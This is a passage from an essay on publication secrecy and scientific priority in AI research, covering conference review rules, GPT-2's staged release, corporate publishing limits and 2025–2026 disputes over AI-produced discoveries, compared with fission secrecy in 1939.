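Conferences also record when a paper arrives, and some keep it confidential for a while. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, took papers for its 2026 meeting until 28 January and planned to tell authors its decisions on 30 April. In between, reviewers could not share a submission or use its ideas. Rejected papers become public only if their authors agree. An author therefore gets a dated record of a result and about three months of confidentiality, but cannot extend that period because the conference publishes the papers it accepts.

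Under the 2027 rules of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline cannot delete it. The paper stays on a public website, and the conference immediately adds their names to it. If an author decides a month after submitting that a paper is dangerous, withdrawing it keeps it out of the conference, but people can still read it.

Conference acceptance matters a great deal to careers. ICLR's organisers write that institutions use it to help allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Citations bring credit more slowly. A third source of credit is the benchmark record, the best score so far on a standard test. Such records lose value quickly. Although Szilard and Zinn's count of fission neutrons would have been just as true in 1946, a record score withheld for six months may no longer be a record. Researchers who wait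 therefore risk losing much of the credit even if nobody repeats their work.

Some claims are announced before there is a paper, and haste can make them wrong. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an October 2025 post in which Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil's post was soon deleted, and the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

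### The two-month rule

Under a contemporaneous-work rule, reviewers should not count a very recent rival paper against a submission. The three conferences set these rules for 2026.

| Conference | Work that counts as contemporaneous | Rivals' papers that are only on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Anything online after 1 March 2026, roughly two months before the usual May deadline | Same rule as for published papers |
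| ICML | Anything public less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | Reviewers follow the custom of the subfield, with help from the area chair |
| ICLR | Papers published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | Authors need not compare their work with them, whatever their age |

NeurIPS still expects authors to cite recent competing papers and compare results where they can. It also gives extra scrutiny to a submission that closely resembles a contemporaneous paper, in case the authors copied it, and counts any paper that influenced the work as prior work, whatever its date. It can therefore still be necessary to verify that a second team worked independently, although the rule gives that team the benefit of the doubt for two months.

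In the earlier model, these rules raise *s*, the share of credit that a second finisher keeps, so a researcher loses less by being overtaken. They probably address the main source of that loss. Hill and Stein found that editors' decisions accounted for most of the citations that overtaken structural biologists lost, and a conference that accepts the second paper removes that part of the loss. It cannot make other researchers cite the second paper as often as the first. The rules also do not reduce what a researcher loses by waiting, since someone who has not submitted anything has nothing to show a hiring committee.

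They also give little protection to someone who is silent for long. Suppose a laboratory withholds a result for six months before submitting it, and rivals publish at the invented rate used earlier, one every two months on average. There is an 86 per cent chance that a rival publishes in the first four months, too early for the rule to apply, and only about a 9 per cent chance that the first rival publishes in the last two months, when it would apply. The Columbia letters of March 1939 would have qualified easily, because they were sent two days before the French note came out. The plutonium letters were withheld for five years and would not have qualified if anyone had published first.

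ICLR's exemption for papers on arXiv protects researchers only against rejection for failing to compare their work with those papers. It has no time limit, which makes it look more generous to someone who has withheld a result, but a reviewer who read the rival's paper a year ago may still find the submission unexciting. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that the judgement of significance is subjective.

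The three rules apply regardless of why an author is late. NeurIPS tells authors to release risky models with safeguards, and to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures when a paper exposes a security flaw. Authors delayed by these steps get the same two months as everyone else.

### The Olympiad announcements of July 2025

In 2025 the organisers of a mathematics contest asked AI companies to hold back results for a few days. The episode shows how companies behave when asked to wait, though it was not publication restraint in the sense used here, because the organisers were not worried about danger.

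The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, took place that July in Queensland, Australia. Several companies tried their models on its six problems, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Three former medallists had graded the answers for the company. Google DeepMind waited until Monday 21 July and could report marks from the Olympiad's coordinators, who grade the students' papers.

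The two companies disagreed about what the organisers had wanted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that his company had respected the Olympiad board's original request that all AI laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their due acclaim. According to a message attributed to one of the coordinators, the request was to wait until a week after the ceremony. Harmonic, a start-up with its own result, said the board had asked it to wait until 28 July, and it did so. Google DeepMind said it had permission to announce its result earlier.

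Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, answered that the company had not been working with the organisers on the test. He said it had told one organiser about its plans and had waited until the ceremony was over, as that organiser asked. Brown said nobody had asked for a longer delay.

Both accounts could be true, since the organisers may have sent the full request only to the companies that cooperated with them. The French had a similar complaint in 1939, when the cable Szilard had promised did not arrive until after their first paper was out. A request to wait needs to reach every competitor in the same words, which even an established institution apparently did not manage with a handful of companies.

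Google DeepMind lost little by waiting. Its score was the same as OpenAI's, the gap was two days, and official marks made its claim more credible. It did lose the first headlines to OpenAI, which the organisers could not penalise because it was not taking part in their arrangement. The coordinators' marks also served partly as a received date, since they showed that DeepMind's result existed before OpenAI's announcement could have influenced it. A company will find it much easier to wait a weekend on those terms than to wait indefinitely with nothing to certify its claim.

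### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

OpenAI had itself delayed releasing a model for safety reasons in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, which wrote fluent English by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the largest.

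| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI publishes the paper and the smallest model |
| May | OpenAI releases a model of about 350 million parameters |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, says he has copied the full model, then decides not to release it |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases a model of 774 million parameters |
| 22 August | Two graduate students at Brown University release their own model of 1.5 billion parameters |
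| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full model and reports no strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI hardly risked its priority, because the paper gave its researchers' names, method and scores, and others could cite it from the first day. The company withheld the model, an approach closer to managed access than to a sealed deposit.

Critics said that withholding the model was itself a way to get attention. OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists before the announcement, and newspapers ran stories about a text generator too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a blog post mocking the hysteria in the press. These critics saw GPT-2 as a larger version of existing models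 and thought the announcement made it seem more dramatic than it was.

OpenAI replied that it wanted to try out a practice the field would need for later, more dangerous models. It may have been sincere despite the publicity around GPT-2, since a company can both believe in the danger and enjoy the coverage. Szilard, by contrast, could gain no fame from a fission paper nobody knew about. A laboratory that announces it is withholding something gets credit for both the discovery and its caution, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it would have kept quiet if that had meant a real sacrifice.

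Withholding only the model also made replication more rewarding. A second laboratory usually earns little credit by repeating a published result, but because nobody outside OpenAI had the full GPT-2, a student who rebuilt it had something worth announcing. Leahy planned to publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He explained that a laboratory that takes time to consider safety should not have to fear that somebody will immediately undercut it. His copy was also weaker than the original, so the world may not have lost much. He became known for the attempt and for the decision, a kind of credit he would not have received if he had kept the decision private.

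Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students at Brown, published their model. They estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that since so many people could build such a model, publishing one would help researchers learn to detect its output. Joliot had made the same argument in April 1939, that silence achieves little unless every capable laboratory joins in. The argument was stronger in 2019 because OpenAI's paper had already described what to build.

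### When the employer decides

Joliot could decide for himself whether to publish, and at Columbia a head of department decided. In the companies that train large models, a researcher usually needs approval to publish, and when the company refuses, its reasons are often commercial.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described what the model could do but not its size, training data or training method. The report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and outsiders could not tell how much OpenAI had withheld for safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, though he expected safety to become more important.

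Google DeepMind had a reputation for publishing more freely. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that the company had made publishing much harder. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

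A former researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer", and the newspaper reported that the new reviews had contributed to some departures. The six-month embargo is three times as long as the window in which conferences excuse a late paper, so if a university group publishes first during the embargo, the researcher has usually lost that protection too. The newspaper's sources chose to talk to a journalist, and some had already left; staff who were content with the rules had less reason to come forward. Their accounts are still the most direct testimony that limits on publication worry researchers because of their own prospects, and the records of 1939 contain nothing as direct from a junior physicist.

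### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep its results private unless staff specifically decided to release them. He feared that some findings would help others build powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to decide in advance whether each idea was fit to share.

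The policy outlasted the research it was meant to protect. In December 2020 MIRI reported that its main closed programme had made less progress than hoped and that it was moving away from that work. In January 2024 it said it would now put policy work and public communication ahead of research.

There is no sign that a rival took the credit for anything MIRI had withheld, so being overtaken seems to have done little harm. Waiting did more, because outsiders could not judge several years of work, and donors and later employers had no papers by which to assess the researchers. Colleagues were not always better informed. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, when it was already becoming more secretive, later recalled learning almost nothing about many of the projects around her. Kowarski's wartime career had depended on senior physicists knowing his work, and researchers lose much of that advantage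 when their organisation also keeps secrets from its own staff.

MIRI's research may have failed simply because it was difficult. Secrecy kept away critics who might have noticed problems sooner, as Placzek did when he corrected Fermi and Szilard, but nobody outside MIRI has seen enough of the work to know whether secrecy contributed to the failure.

### Pay in place of papers

Companies now pay researchers something like the salary supplement that Szilard proposed, which neither MIRI nor Columbia could offer. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was talking about a competitor, so the figure should be treated with caution. The same spring, Business Insider reported that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a rival for up to a year while the company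 kept paying them.

Offers on that scale suggest that companies can identify valuable researchers even when their recent work is secret. Researchers talk and move between laboratories. The GPT-4 report also listed its contributors by the part of the project they had worked on, so rivals could see whom to hire without learning how the model worked.

This benefits established researchers most. Many of the researchers whom companies compete for made their names with papers published before the restrictions. A new graduate has no such record, and a name in a long list of contributors does not show what one person can do. High pay also does little to help a researcher return to a university, where committees still count publications.

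As of late 2026, AI companies publish scientific results that their models have produced, sometimes in great numbers, but say little about the models. A biologist at one of these companies can therefore put her name to a discovery, while the engineer who improved the model may have to keep quiet about the work. Competition for conference places has also become fiercer. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* list 19,814 submissions, 70 per cent more than the year before, and an acceptance rate of 27 per cent.

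ICLR's organisers say both established researchers and newcomers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce far more papers than anyone can review. For 2027 they limited every author to 20 submissions, and authors working without a co-author who has published at a major conference to one. They had good reasons for the stricter limit, since reviewers accepted papers without such a co-author at about half the usual rate. But a newcomer who can submit only one paper has more to lose than a professor by withholding it.

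### The enzyme that two groups found

In September 2026 a young biologist said that an AI company had announced his unpublished discovery. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had described the find on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe using Claude to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours and chose 20 candidates from more than 200,000 genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In viruses that infect bacteria,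 one copy found an array of repeated DNA next to the genes for an unusual enzyme and an unknown protein. Nobody yet knows what this system does.

Anthropic claimed priority for the repeats and the extra protein, but not for the enzyme itself, which earlier studies had identified, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

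A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his group had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that its finding came from the group's work.

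Mestre's claim is more careful than some of the headlines. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he put drafts of his dissertation and analyses into a private Claude account but cannot show that Anthropic took anything. He says information about his work might somehow have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more likely that the company's scientists knew more and gave more direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

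A third possibility is that Claude and the Copenhagen group found the same pattern independently. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told the same reporters that groups often converge on a result. He also pointed out that the preprint's lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Good biologists searching the same public databases with similar questions could well find the same pattern. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

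Anthropic gets most of the credit under the priority rule because it announced the result first. Mestre's dated drafts could establish that he had the result before the announcement, but some of the record is in an account run by Anthropic, whose claim he disputes. A copy lodged with his university, or a hash commitment, would have given him a date that did not depend on a competitor. Neither would show where Anthropic's idea came from. To settle that, someone independent would have to examine the model's training data and the instructions the scientists gave it.

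He had kept quiet until the work was ready, as researchers ordinarily do, and nobody has suggested that the work was dangerous. The dispute is still relevant to withholding dangerous results, because the longer researchers withhold a result, the longer they run the same risk. Finkelstein expects many scientists to think twice before putting unpublished results into these tools. If so, the fear of being overtaken would make them more secretive with the tools and probably quicker to publish.

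### 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had a similar dispute with OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* gives OpenAI's account of how this began. The company put its model to work on the prize problems and spent millions of dollars on computing only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Its belief about Anthropic also led it to hurry publication. The physicists of 1939 had also raced against rivals they knew little about. After the proof came out, an academic who worked with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished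 work, which OpenAI denies.

Later that month OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company did not name the problems or say when it would publish the solutions, and mathematicians complained. Galileo had circulated his jumbled letters, but OpenAI gave no proof, list or hash code, so its announcement could not have supported its claim to priority if somebody else had then published one of the solutions. The announcement could still discourage mathematicians, who could not tell whether the problem they were working on was already solved.

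On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. It also reported that it had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Readers need that number to judge how selective the successes are, just as they need to know how many sealed envelopes a researcher deposited. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Corrected papers appear as new versions, and the old ones stay public.

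According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI removed three manuscripts the day after releasing the papers, because somebody had found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It will take a long time to establish which of so many papers are correct, but their claims to priority already date from their release.

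An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies mainly to publish promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, and not to turn results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed part of this, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it gave neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until other people can use the model, they should treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt.

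He questions how the proofs were produced. Readers can check that a proof is correct without the model, but credit for it depends on where it came from. If a person steered the model, or if the model had seen someone's unpublished notes, part of the credit belongs to someone else. Only the company has the records that would show whether either happened.

The advisers wanted more disclosure than OpenAI gave, whereas Szilard's circle had asked for less disclosure. Mathematicians objected to a competitor that could work on thousands of problems at once and choose when to announce the answers, though they saw no danger in the proofs themselves. For someone working slowly on a known problem, such a competitor raises *λ*, the rate at which rivals reach the same result, and so makes any period of silence riskier.

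### How far the parallel with 1939 holds

Near-simultaneous discovery is as common now as it was in 1939. The Paris and Columbia groups were days apart, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same Olympiad score within a weekend, and in the enzyme dispute two groups had the same pattern and a third had a related one. These cases make a laboratory's fear of losing its claim reasonable, even if the biologists Hill and Stein studied exaggerated the risk.

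Laboratories also still doubt that others will keep quiet. Joliot refused partly because he could not tell who had agreed to what, and the two companies at the Olympiad gave conflicting impressions of the request. Instant communication helps modern laboratories only if they tell each other the truth about unfinished work, which commercial rivals seldom do.

In both periods, withholding results put junior researchers' careers at risk. Mestre's position resembles Anderson's more than Joliot's, since a first discovery matters most to someone without a reputation. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke of a career killer was plainly making the same point Szilard had made to Briggs in 1940.

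In 1939 advocates of secrecy could argue with a handful of physicists one at a time, and Fermi gave way to his friends. At a company, the decision to withhold a result may belong to managers who answer to investors, whatever the researcher thinks of the danger. Their control could make restraint easier, because one instruction binds thousands of employees. But an appeal to a scientist's conscience, or an offer of scientific credit, may reach somebody who has no say.

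Commercial secrecy makes it harder to tell why researchers are withholding results. When physicists in several countries stopped publishing on fission at the start of the war, other physicists could reasonably infer why. A company that publishes nothing about its training methods may be protecting the public or its profits, and Google DeepMind's six-month embargo would look the same in either case. A rival therefore learns little from the company's silence and has less reason to withhold its own results in response.

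Results in machine learning also spread through products, whereas the Collège de France sold nothing that would reveal the number of fission neutrons. When a company sells access to a new model, competitors see what is now possible and can study the model's answers even if no paper appears. Withholding papers but not products would therefore leave much of the secret exposed. In this respect, GPT-2 is the better comparison with a withheld fission paper, since OpenAI held back the model and published the article.

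The most obvious difference between machine learning and fission research is the number of participants. In early 1939, two laboratories were trying to detect fission neutrons by the method that worked, and an agreement to withhold results needed perhaps a dozen signatures. The thousands of authors at ICLR could not make such an agreement. Even if a pact had only 100 members, each with a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all would do so is only 37 per cent.

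Some results, though, have far fewer potential discoverers. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and a finding that depends on one of those models may have no more potential discoverers than fission neutrons had. But the group does not stay that small for long. Just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two students released a copy they had built with cloud computing, so an agreement among the leading companies might delay others by months rather than years.

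### Credit or commerce

People who study or work in the field could draw either of two conclusions about why laboratories disclose what they do.

One view is that the scientific reward for priority still drives disclosure because companies need to hire researchers who want it. Researchers trained in universities want their names on papers, and some leave when they cannot publish. A company that never lets them publish must pay more to keep them. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete to be first with proofs in number theory, which earn no obvious revenue. On this view, a conference that protected the priority of researchers who wait to publish would make restraint easier, because staff would have one less reason to press for early publication.

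The other explanation is that commercial competition determines what companies disclose, and that they use scientific credit to compete. Hindustan Times calls the companies' mathematical work an unusual form of marketing for their best models. Scripps News notes that shares in gene-editing firms fell shortly after Anthropic's announcement, although Anthropic had not shown that its system could edit genes. A discovery can impress customers and investors even if it brings in no sales itself. This would explain why companies announce results quickly and withhold the methods that gave them an advantage.

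That pattern could reflect either motive, because Strevens expects scientists who care only about credit to do much the same, publishing finished discoveries and keeping their methods to themselves. Cases where credit and commercial interest conflict are more informative. When Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to publish and the company saw a commercial reason to wait, the company prevailed, and some of them left. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 although its staff could have earned a great deal of scientific credit by publishing them.

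Commercial interest seems to decide what large companies release, while the wish for credit affects who stays and how much the company has to pay them. It works differently in universities. Gokaslan and Cohen had no product to protect when they released their copy of GPT-2, and Mestre's complaint is about recognition. A promise to honour the date of a withheld result could influence researchers like them, but it would do little to restrain a company that expects to lose customers by waiting.
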